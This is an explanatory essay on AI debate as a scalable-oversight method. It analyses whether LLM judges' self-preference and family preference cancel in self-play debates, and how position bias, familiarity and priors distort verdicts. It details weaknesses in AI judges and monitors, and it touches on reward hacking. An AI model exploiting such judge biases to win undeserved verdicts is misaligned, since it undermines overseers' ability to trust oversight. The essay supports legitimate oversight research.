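# Whether judge self-preference matters when both AI debaters are copies of one model

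## What are self-play debate and judge self-preference?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two language models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or another language model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found the right answer can still tell which side's argument is sound. In many experiments both debaters are copies of one model, which is called self-play debate. A debate between two different models is called cross-play debate.

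Language models are cheap and fast judges, but they can show self-preference, a tendency to favour text that the judge's own model wrote beyond what its quality warrants. This is an obvious worry when a model judges a debate between itself and a rival. In self-play debate, where both debaters are copies of one model, self-preference should not affect which debater wins, because any bonus the judge gives one side it should also give the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took this view in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, writing that the bias is "not an issue for our self-play debates", but it is much less clear that the argument holds for which answer wins.

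### The original proposal

The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They started from a problem with human feedback. People can train a model by demonstrating a task, or by rating the model's attempts at it, but some tasks are too complicated for a person even to rate. Their remedy was to have a second model point out what is wrong with the first one's answer, and to let the first one reply. The game runs like this:

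1. Both players see a question.
2. Each player states an answer.
3. The players take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads everything and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player maximises its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater is trying to win, they steer the debate towards the point that decides it, and the judge only has to get that point right rather than weigh every fact about the two places.

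Debate relies on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge far weaker than the debaters can still reach the truth. They say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify proposed solutions to problems in the class NP. If the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out perfect play in any game of polynomial length.

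Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so the only experiment with an AI judge used images. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on the pixels the players chose.

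### How experimenters run debates between language models

Khan and colleagues turned the proposal into a test that later experimenters copied or adapted. Its design is still worth knowing in detail, although newer models have long surpassed the ones they used.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each question, the experimenters kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater. Only the debaters could read the story. Their information advantage over the judge represented the advantage in ability that a very capable model might one day have over its overseer.

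Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the other's arguments from earlier rounds. The experimenters capped each argument at 150 words because model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Before arguing, a debater could reason in a scratchpad hidden from the opponent and the judge. It could also quote the story, and a text-matching tool marked which quotations were genuine. A model judge ruled on each transcript twice, the second time with the debaters' order swapped, because model judges also favour answers in certain positions.

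Model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% accurate when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without debate to 88% with it.

Hiding the story from the judge mattered a good deal. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which GPT-4 served as both debaters and the judge, all with the same information. On nine of ten benchmarks, the judge did worse than a single model answering without debate. Their explanation was that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can rely on that knowledge and ignore the transcript.

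Assigning the answers departs from the original game. Irving and colleagues let the players choose what to argue for, and both may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. (They did assign a liar in the digit experiment, to test whether honesty wins.) In Khan and colleagues' design, one debater must always defend a wrong answer.

Proposer-critic debate replaces the two assigned answers with a single solution, which one debater proposes and the other criticises. The judge decides whether the solution is right. In the version tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose together. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) made the contest adversarial and used it to train a model on mathematics problems. They polled the judge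 eight times per debate. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

In assigned-answer debate, both sides have the same job, and an experimenter can have them swap answers and run the debate again. Proposer-critic debate has no equivalent swap. If two copies of one model exchange roles, the judge still sees one solution and one response to it, written by the same model as before.

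### Win rate and judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues used two measures that are easy to confuse. One is the debater win rate, the share of debates that one debater wins. Suppose debaters $D_1$ and $D_2$ argue over $N$ questions before a judge $J$, each defending one of the two candidate answers. If $J$ picks $D_1$'s answer on $k$ of the questions, the win rate of $D_1$ is $k/N$. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, the experimenters had the debaters swap answers, repeated the debates and averaged the two win rates. A debater whose averaged win rate exceeds one half is the more persuasive of the pair. This measure can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

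Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, so measuring it requires knowing which answer is correct. Khan and colleagues defined it for self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself, as $\alpha(D, J) = \alpha(D, D, J)$. They ranked 20 debaters by persuasiveness in a cross-play tournament, then measured judge accuracy when each debated its own copy on a separate set of questions. The more persuasive debaters produced more accurate judgements.

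Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also measured win rates and judge accuracy separately when they trained a model to debate. They calculated win rates from a round-robin in which the debaters traded sides, and judge accuracy from debates in which each model argued against itself. Training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points.

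### Why the debaters are copies

The oldest reason for using copies is that they are equally strong. Irving and colleagues worried that a much stronger player could tell lies its opponent couldn't refute, and pointed out that giving both players the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) removes the mismatch without any drawback.

Using copies of one model also simplifies training. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model that played proposer in about half of each batch and critic in the other half, with both roles updating the same weights. The opponent then improves as fast as the player, which is how self-play produced strong programs for Go and chess.

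Using copies of one model also makes judge accuracy easier to interpret, because it removes the difference in skill between debaters. If a strong model defended the right answer against a weak one, the judge's high accuracy could be due to that difference. With copies, accuracy should reflect how much easier the right answer is to defend. It can also reflect anything else that makes the judge lean towards one answer, which using copies doesn't prevent.

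Two copies of one model can still write different things because they argue for different answers or play different roles, and they may also have different prompts. Khan and colleagues advised against prompting the two sides differently in assigned-answer debate. A model told that its answer is wrong tends to concede, and any difference in behaviour could reveal the wrong answer to the judge. In real use, nobody would know which debater to tell that its answer is wrong.

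### What self-preference means

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the standard definitions. Self-preference is when a language model favours its own outputs over texts from other models and from people. Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from those other texts. The two tended to rise together in the paper's experiments, but the definitions allow a model to prefer its own text without being able to recognise it.

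They use "self" in an empirical sense, to mean that the text came from the same underlying model that is now judging it. They make no claim about whether the model has a notion of itself. The bias could come from something as simple as the model preferring the sentence structures it tends to write.

A strong model that rates its own summary above a weak model's may be correct, so Panickssery and colleagues separate justified self-preference from disproportionate self-preference. Only the disproportionate kind, where a model prefers its own text even though the alternative is as good or better, counts as a bias.

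Family preference is self-preference extended to related models, such as others from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for text quality and found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separated it from self-preference by having no judge score its own output.

Family preference is often more relevant to debate than literal self-preference, because the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters, and the handiest weaker model is usually a smaller or older one from the same developer. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge, all within one developer, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both a debater and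 a judge, so literal self-preference was possible. Arnesen and colleagues are an exception because they used models from different developers, with Llama debaters and a GPT-4-Turbo judge.

None of this establishes how large either bias is in a debate. Panickssery and colleagues measured self-preference on summaries of news articles, where the judge compares finished texts without any rebuttals.

### Which debater wins, and which answer wins

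Asking whether self-preference "matters" in self-play debate runs two questions together. Does the bias change which debater wins? Does it change which answer wins?

Suppose two copies of one model, X and Y, debate twice about why a ship turned back. The correct answer is "mutiny" and the incorrect answer is "illness". X defends "illness" and Y defends "mutiny" in the first debate, and they swap sides in the second. Suppose also that the model writes in its most characteristic style when it defends "illness" and more stiffly when it defends "mutiny". The judge is a third copy that gives credit for the characteristic style, so it picks "illness" both times.

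X and Y have each won one debate, so each has a win rate of 50%. The judge has favoured neither debater, but it has been wrong both times. Swapping the order in which it reads the arguments would not help, because each answer keeps its style in either order. If a perfectly fair judge had picked "mutiny" both times, X and Y would also have won 50% each, so an experimenter who looked only at win rates could not tell the two judges apart. This case is invented, and experiments would be needed to show whether real models behave this way.

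## Why should the bias cancel when both debaters are copies?

Khan and colleagues argue that self-preference can be ignored in self-play because adding the same bonus to both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is ahead. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, which varies a lot between models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight anonymous answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by anywhere from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias can also be negative. Among the judges compared in *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on one dataset, where a minus sign means that a judge underrated its own answers relative to other judges.

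In self-play debate, this variation should not matter because both copies get the same bonus or penalty. The same reasoning applies to family preference, since a judge from the same developer favours both debaters and an unrelated judge favours neither.

But this only covers a bonus for authorship. A verdict also depends on other things, only some of which cancel between copies.

### A model of the verdict

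It helps to work in log-odds. If a judge picks answer A with probability $P(A)$ and answer B with probability $P(B)$, the log-odds for A are the natural logarithm of $P(A)/P(B)$. A value of 0 means an even chance, 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and −1 means about 27%. On this scale, separate influences on the verdict can simply be added up:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\pi_A-\pi_B) + (q_A-q_B) + w_f(f_A-f_B) + w_s(s_A-s_B) + (o_A-o_B)$$

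- $\pi$ is the judge's prior, the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer before reading any argument.
- $q$ is the strength of the argument for that answer.
- $f$ is the familiarity of the text, meaning how probable the judge model finds it word by word, and $w_f$ is the weight the judge gives to familiarity.
- $s$ is authorship. It equals 1 if the judge's own model or family wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and $w_s$ is the size of the bonus.
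- $o$ is the advantage of a text's place in the order of presentation.

This is an explanatory model, not a fitted one. Its purpose is to keep the five influences apart.

Most parts of this model are standard. The simplest related model is Bradley-Terry, in which the log-odds that one item beats another are the difference between their strengths (*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, 2025). Statisticians added order effects to it decades ago, and *DIAL* (2026) cites a version from 1977. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) includes terms for position and for the difference in the judge's affinity for the two models it compares. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits terms for quality, position, length and family to 65,208 judgements. Neither of these last two models has a term for prior belief or for familiarity.

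A good reason not to fit the five-term version to debate verdicts is that verdicts alone can't separate the quality of a text from a bias towards some fixed feature of it, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proved. One can lower the estimated weight of the bias, raise the estimated quality of every text with that feature to match, and predict exactly the same verdicts. On 48 pools of real verdicts about answers that differed in wordiness, every value of the bias weight fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Position bias is the exception, because an experimenter can show the same two texts in both orders.

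Any statistical fit to ordinary debate transcripts would therefore confound argument strength with familiarity. A judge that picks a fluent argument might be rewarding its fluency or its content, and the verdict is the same either way.

### Authorship cancels exactly

In self-play debate with a judge from the same family, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are both 1. With an unrelated judge, both are 0. Either way, $s_A - s_B$ is zero, so the term vanishes in every debate, whatever the value of $w_s$. Liu and colleagues build this into their family term, which is 1 or −1 if only one of the two texts comes from the judge's family and 0 if both or neither do.

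Katoch and colleagues give a rough estimate of the bias that cancels. Using GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, they estimated its affinity for models from its own family at 0.411 on the log-odds scale, though they report no confidence interval. In an otherwise even contest between a family member and an outsider, a bonus of that size would let the family member win 60% of the time. When both debaters are copies of the family member, both get the same bonus, so it doesn't change either one's chance of winning.

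The bonus cancels exactly only if the judge adds it to each argument's strength. A judge might instead multiply the strength of arguments written by its own model, and a shared multiplier doesn't cancel. If the two arguments have strengths of 2 and 1 and the multiplier is 1.5, the strengths become 3 and 1.5, and the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.5. The better argument is still ahead, but the judge's prior now counts for less relative to the arguments.

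A more serious problem is that $s$ depends on where the text came from, but a judge reading an anonymous transcript sees only the words. It may react to how closely those words resemble its own writing, which can differ between two texts by the same model. If so, the effect belongs in the familiarity term, where the cancellation is much weaker.

### Order averages out, at a price

Using copies does not remove bias caused by the order of presentation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested three judges on pairs of similar answers, made by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each question, and found a strong position bias in all three. Some later models are no better. In data reanalysed by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked whichever response came first in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs.

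The usual remedy is to swap the order of the answers and have the judge read them again. If going first adds $\beta$ to an answer's log-odds, answer A gains $\beta$ in one reading and loses it in the other, so averaging the log-odds removes $\beta$. But this requires the judge's probabilities, and experimenters often have only its verdicts, or they average the probabilities instead of the log-odds. The swap then keeps the bias from favoring either answer, but some of the distortion remains.

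Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good arguments 90% of the time, and A's argument is better by 1 unit of log-odds. Without position bias, the judge would pick A 73% of the time. With it, the judge picks A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% when A comes second, for an average of 60%. A still comes out ahead, but by much less than it should, because position decides many of the verdicts.

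Liu and colleagues derived the size of this loss. When two texts are close in quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's sensitivity to quality by about $1-D^2$, where $D$ is the chance that it picks the first of two equally good texts minus the chance that it picks the second. For the judge above, $D$ is 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. After averaging, the median sensitivity of 15 real judges was 93% of its position-adjusted value, but Llama-4-Scout's was only 54%.

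Showing the judge each debate once, in random order, takes less compute than showing it in both orders. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two methods and found no significant difference in mean judge accuracy. They concluded that randomising was enough, even though their judges often showed more position bias in debate than in other formats. Randomising balances the order term over many debates, but each verdict still contains it.

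If debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's final argument without facing a reply. Swapping the order of the speeches in a finished transcript doesn't change who had that chance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between turn-taking and simultaneous arguments, so this asymmetry may not matter much in practice. They also generated new debates for the reverse order, whereas Khan and colleagues reused the same arguments.

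### Familiarity cancels only on average, and the prior not at all

Two copies of one model write different text because they defend different answers and usually choose words with some randomness. So $f_A$ and $f_B$ will differ in almost any debate. This matters if judges reward familiarity. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges tended to rate low-perplexity responses more highly than human evaluators did.

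In self-play, the difference between $f_A$ and $f_B$ can average zero over many debates, favouring neither answer overall. This happens if both copies have the same prompt and settings and the side a copy argues doesn't affect how familiar its text is, because $f_A$ and $f_B$ are then two draws from the same distribution. If one side's text tends to be more familiar, perhaps because the model writes more naturally when it defends what it already believes, the average is not zero and the judge systematically leans towards that side.

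The judge's prior doesn't depend on the debaters. If a judge gives "illness" a 70% chance before reading the debate, "illness" starts with a lead of 0.85 in log-odds, regardless of which copy defends it or where its argument appears. This lead helps when the prior favors the correct answer, but otherwise the debater with the correct answer has to overcome it to win.

### Why each copy still wins half its debates

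The even win rates in the ship example illustrate a general rule: neither of these surviving terms can show up in the debater win rate, provided the experimenter assigns the answers at random. The proof is short. Call the copies X and Y, and let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks answer A on some question. Because the copies are interchangeable, $p$ is the same whichever of them defends A. A coin toss gives A to X half the time. X then wins with probability $p$ when it defends A and $1-p$ when it defends B, so its overall chance of winning is

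$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The $p$ cancels, so X's expected win rate is still 50% even if the judge has a prior so strong that it ignores the debate, or gives the verdict to the more familiar text every time. But if A is the correct answer on every question, judge accuracy is the average of $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

An even win rate in self-play is not evidence that the verdicts are undistorted, because it follows from having two copies of the same model debate each other. In cross-play the win rate is informative because it reflects differences between the two models, including any difference in how much the judge favours them.

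The proof also requires that the order of presentation not depend on which copy is which. If X always goes first and the judge always picks the first argument, X wins every debate. A self-play win rate far from 50% is therefore a sign that the set-up treats the copies differently, such as through a fixed order or unequal prompts. Small departures from 50% could easily be chance, since the rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points over 400 independent debates.

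### What an even-handed bias can cost

A familiarity gap can do harm even if it averages zero, as a worked example shows. Suppose a judge always picks the answer with positive log-odds, and the prior, authorship and order terms are zero. The correct side's margin in argument strength varies across debates, following a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The judge is right whenever the margin is above zero, which happens in 84.1% of debates.

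Now add a familiarity gap, already multiplied by its weight. Let it be independent of the margin, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that it helps the wrong answer exactly as often as the right one. The combined margin still has a mean of 1, but the variances add, and its standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{2}$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, judge accuracy becomes

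$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 76.0\%.$$

The bias lowers the judge's accuracy by eight percentage points even though it favours neither side. The judge is right most of the time without the bias, so there are more correct verdicts to flip than wrong ones. The familiarity gap changes the verdict from right to wrong in 13.2% of all debates and from wrong to right in only 5.1%.

Accuracy falls as the spread of the gap grows, even though each copy still wins half its debates. Accuracy is 81.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 67.3% with a standard deviation of 2, and it approaches 50% as the spread increases further.

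These spreads are invented, so the example doesn't show how large the loss is in real debates. If the gap is independent of the side argued, it is just noise, no worse than any other random error in judging, and an experimenter could reduce its effect by running several fresh debates on each question and pooling the results. If the gap tends to favour one answer, pooling more debates won't remove that bias.

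### Judges that score one text at a time

The argument so far assumes that the judge compares two texts, so any bonus they share cancels. Many judges instead give a numerical rating to a single text, which *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls direct assessment and distinguishes from pairwise assessment. Under direct assessment, a bonus shared by two texts raises both ratings.

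If the experimenter picks the text with the higher rating, the bonus still cancels unless it pushes both ratings to the top of the scale. For example, if two arguments deserve 8 and 9.5 out of 10 and the judge adds 2 points to each, both get 10 and the difference between them is lost.

The bias does not cancel at all when the decision depends on the level of a single rating. Suppose a judge accepts a solution if it rates the log-odds of the solution being right above zero. Half the solutions are correct and half are wrong, and their log-odds average 1 and −1 respectively, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The judge accepts 84.1% of the correct solutions and 15.9% of the wrong ones. If it adds an authorship bonus of 0.5 to every solution, it accepts 93.3% of the correct ones and 30.9% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises from 16% to about a quarter.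 The same bonus would not affect a pairwise contest between copies, because both would receive it.

Ratings also reflect how strict a judge is in general, which can hide self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, which could be mistaken for a bias against its own answers. But it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. A judge's general strictness doesn't affect its rankings, though it does affect which answers pass an acceptance threshold.

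In proposer-critic debate, a bonus for the proposer's text pushes the judge towards acceptance, and a bonus for a hostile critic's text pushes the judge towards rejection. These bonuses cancel only if the judge gives the two texts equal weight. If the judge mainly assesses the solution and treats the criticism as advice, part of the proposer's bonus remains. In a version like that of Elasky and colleagues, where the critic may agree with the proposer, both bonuses can push towards acceptance. These predictions follow from the model and would need testing.

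In consultancy, which Khan and colleagues used as a baseline, a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Any authorship bonus goes to the answer the consultant defends, with no second debater's text to offset it. Model judges were only 54% accurate with consultancy, well below their accuracy with debate, but self-preference needn't explain any of that difference, because a judge who hears only one side is easier to mislead anyway.

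A self-play debate can also involve one-sided scoring before the judge sees it. To make their debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sampled up to 32 versions of each argument and had GPT-4-Turbo choose the best. It scored each version against a dummy opponent that argued only "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." When GPT-4-Turbo was also the debater, it had written only one of the two texts, so the authorship terms did not cancel. This authorship bonus couldn't affect the choice, because every version had the same author and would get the same bonus. But the versions could still differ in familiarity, and a scorer that rewards familiarity would tend to pick the one most like its own writing.

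## What happens when the judge is related to only one debater?

In a cross-play debate between a model from the judge's family and an outsider, the authorship terms no longer cancel. The related debater has $s = 1$ and the outsider has $s = 0$, so the full bonus $w_s$ affects the verdict. Having the debaters swap answers and repeat the debate doesn't remove the bonus, because it depends on which model is debating rather than which answer it defends.

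Suppose two equally skilled debaters are assigned answers at random, and whichever gets the correct answer gains an advantage of 1 in log-odds. A fair judge would be right in 73.1% of debates, and each debater would win half of them. Now suppose the judge is related to one debater and favors it by 0.411 in log-odds, which is Katoch and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's family preference. This judge is right 80.4% of the time when its relative defends the correct answer, but only 64.3% of the time when the other debater does. Overall, the relative wins 58% of the debates, while the judge's accuracy is 72.4%, less than one point below the fair judge's.

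This is the reverse of the ship example, where both copies won half their debates and the judge was always wrong. Here the win rate is misleading but accuracy barely falls, and only because each debater defends the correct answer equally often. If the outsider always defended it, accuracy would stay at 64.3%.

### A possible case in cross-play debates

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues may have encountered this bias in 2024, in one of the few debate experiments where the question came up. The models they used are now several generations old. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Five had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the last combined text with images. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B, all from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the main experiments,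 two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated each other, so any effect of authorship on the judge's preference cancelled out, whichever model was judging.

They also ran a cross-play tournament with five debaters. These were the four models just listed and a second Gemini Pro 1.5 debater, which wrote four candidate arguments each time and submitted the one it picked as most persuasive. Each debate had only opening arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 sampled pairings, and they also calculated results with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge.

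They turned the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If a player wins a share $p$ of its games against an opponent, the usual formula puts the player ahead by

$$\Delta = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A bias that raises a debater's win rate from 50% to 55% is worth about 35 Elo points. The same 35 points would raise an 80% win rate to only 83%, so a fixed bias changes win rates most when the debaters are well matched. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used 500 instead of the usual 400 as the constant in the Elo formula, which makes a 55% win rate worth about 44 points on their scale. Ratings from different papers can't be compared without checking this constant.

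Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability suggested. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues speculated that the judges preferred text from their own model family, but they did not test this. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at debating than at other tasks.

The tournament couldn't have shown whether the judge favored models from its own family, because GPT-3.5 was the only debater from outside Google. A family bonus would cancel out in debates between two Google models and count against GPT-3.5 in all of its debates. If the bonus were the same size for every Google model, it would produce the same win rates as GPT-3.5 being less persuasive. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same debates would have helped distinguish these explanations, because any family bonus would then have gone to GPT-3.5.

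The experimenters also gave each debater in the tournament separate ratings for defending the correct answer and the wrong answer. All five had a higher rating with the correct answer. An additive family bonus would lower both of GPT-3.5's ratings by the same amount, so it can't explain the gap between them.

An authorship bonus could also distort Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters produce more accurate judgements. They measured persuasiveness in cross-play debates, where the bonus may not cancel. A judge related to some of the debaters could therefore misrate their persuasiveness, making its relationship with accuracy look stronger or weaker than it is.

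### How strongly do judges favour their relatives?

The best estimate of family preference on its own comes from *Who Judges Matters*, although it tested ordinary chat answers rather than debates. It used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own text.

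The experimenters measured the bias by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. They calculated how much more support Qwen's answers got from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges, and did the same for each family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measures which family writes better answers. By that method, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16.0 percentage points and the Yi judge showed almost no bias, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

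By this second method, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, at 7.6 points each. The lift was positive for all four families, ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

For a debate between a relative and an outsider, 6.7 points is slightly too high, because the judges used for comparison also favor their own families, which are sometimes the opponent. On average, a judge gave its own family 55.1% of the available points in contests with the other three. Averaging over all four families removes the differences in quality, so a relative would beat an equally good outsider roughly 55% of the time, an advantage of about 35 Elo points.

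Quality differences don't seem to explain the preference. In a regression on the log-odds scale, the coefficient for being in the judge's family was 0.270 on its own and 0.301 after the experimenters controlled for quality, length, style similarity and other factors. They also had people compare some of the answers without knowing which models wrote them. Adding these human verdicts to the regression barely changed the coefficient, which was 0.370 without them and 0.382 with them on the same subset. But the annotators often disagreed with each other, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

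The coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%, when the experimenters controlled for how probable the judge found each text, but it remained statistically significant. They describe this as an association rather than proof that familiarity causes the preference, because a third factor could make a relative's text both more predictable and better liked. They also measured probability over only the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, much of the apparent bonus for authorship may reflect familiarity, and copies of one model don't necessarily write text that is equally familiar to the judge.

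A judge with more consistent verdicts could show a larger family preference than the 6.7 points measured here. The judges in this experiment changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed, and the experimenters scored each of those pairs as a tie, which removed any family preference on them from the results. The lift was 21.1 points on the remaining pairs, but that isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group and some judges contributed more of them than others.

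A judge's preference for its own model family varies a good deal with the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges pass work that has objectively failed. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed failures by its one relative in the experiment, GPT-oss-120B, about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.6, and Gemma 3 12B was slightly stricter with its relatives than with unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote among judges, both Llama judges and both Claude judges were stricter with their relatives.

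The GPT-5 figure probably exaggerates the bias, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues restricted the comparison to the outputs that judges found hardest to assess, GPT-5's ratio for its own code fell from 20 to 14. That is still far above 1, so difficulty explains only part of the apparent bias. They also found that self-preference was considerably worse when judges compared two texts than when they assessed one at a time, which is worrying for cross-play debate, where the judge compares two debaters.

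Other recent results are weaker or harder to interpret. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, only the Google judge clearly favoured models from its own maker after the experimenters controlled for quality. The effects for the Anthropic and OpenAI judges were negligible or not statistically significant. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The experimenters could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was favouring a relative or assessing quality differently from the other judges.

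### Why a negative bias is also a problem

Some judges do not favour their own text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that were about equally good. To find these pairs, they collected answers to 100 questions and had two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each answer out of 10. They treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

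Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of answers that included one of its own, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often the same model picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

Of the 20 models, eight had a positive bias, nine had a negative bias and three were near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the most positive bias, at +30.7 points. It picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, at −22.9 points (19.3% against 42.2%). The average bias across all 20 models was less than 2 points, even though 17 of them had a statistically significant bias, so the average doesn't show how biased any one judge is.

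A negative bias also favours one side, because debate is zero-sum and a penalty for one debater is a bonus for the other. In the example at the start of this section, changing the family bonus from 0.411 to −0.411 would lower the relative's win rate from 58% to 42% and leave judge accuracy at 72.4%. An experimenter who chose a judge with a negative bias to avoid favouritism would be favouring the outsider. Two judges with opposite biases could offset each other, but only if the biases were about the same size on the task in question.

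A bias near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is reliable. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.1 points because its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. It almost never picked the same answer in both orders, whether or not one of the answers was its own, so self-preference could hardly appear.

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the scores behind them. The two scoring models agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. If they consistently undervalue a quality that a judge rightly values in its own writing, the method would show a bias that isn't there. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, concentrating on close cases, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs.

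The direction of the bias also depends on the task, not only on the judge's developer. *Play Favorites* found family preference in Claude judges, and Pombal and colleagues found the same on code but the opposite on medical conversations. Llama judges tend to have weak or negative biases, though not on every task. An experimenter who needs to know the direction would have to measure it for that judge on that kind of text.

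### When self-play is no longer symmetric

In some debates that look like self-play, the judge doesn't have the same relationship to both sides, so the authorship terms don't cancel. The table below lists several ways this can happen. In the second column, the judge is another copy of the original debater, and in the third, it is an unrelated model.

| Change to one side | Judge is a copy of the original debater | Judge is from an unrelated family |
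|---|---|---|
| One debater gets further training while the other stays frozen | Differs: the judge is identical to the frozen debater and a relative of the trained one | Same: related to neither |
| An older checkpoint replaces one debater | Differs: the judge is identical to the current debater and a relative of the older one | Same: related to neither |
| A model from another family rewrites one debater's arguments | Differs: only the other debater's words come from the judge's family | Same, unless the rewriter is from the judge's family |
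| A model from another family replaces the critic | Differs: the judge is related only to the proposer | Same, unless the new critic is from the judge's family |
| One debater picks the best of several drafts | Same: identical to both | Same: related to neither |

Suppose an experimenter tests whether training has made a debater more persuasive by having it debate an earlier checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at some point in its training. If the newer version wins 55% of the debates, it could be more persuasive, or the judge could favor it for some other reason.

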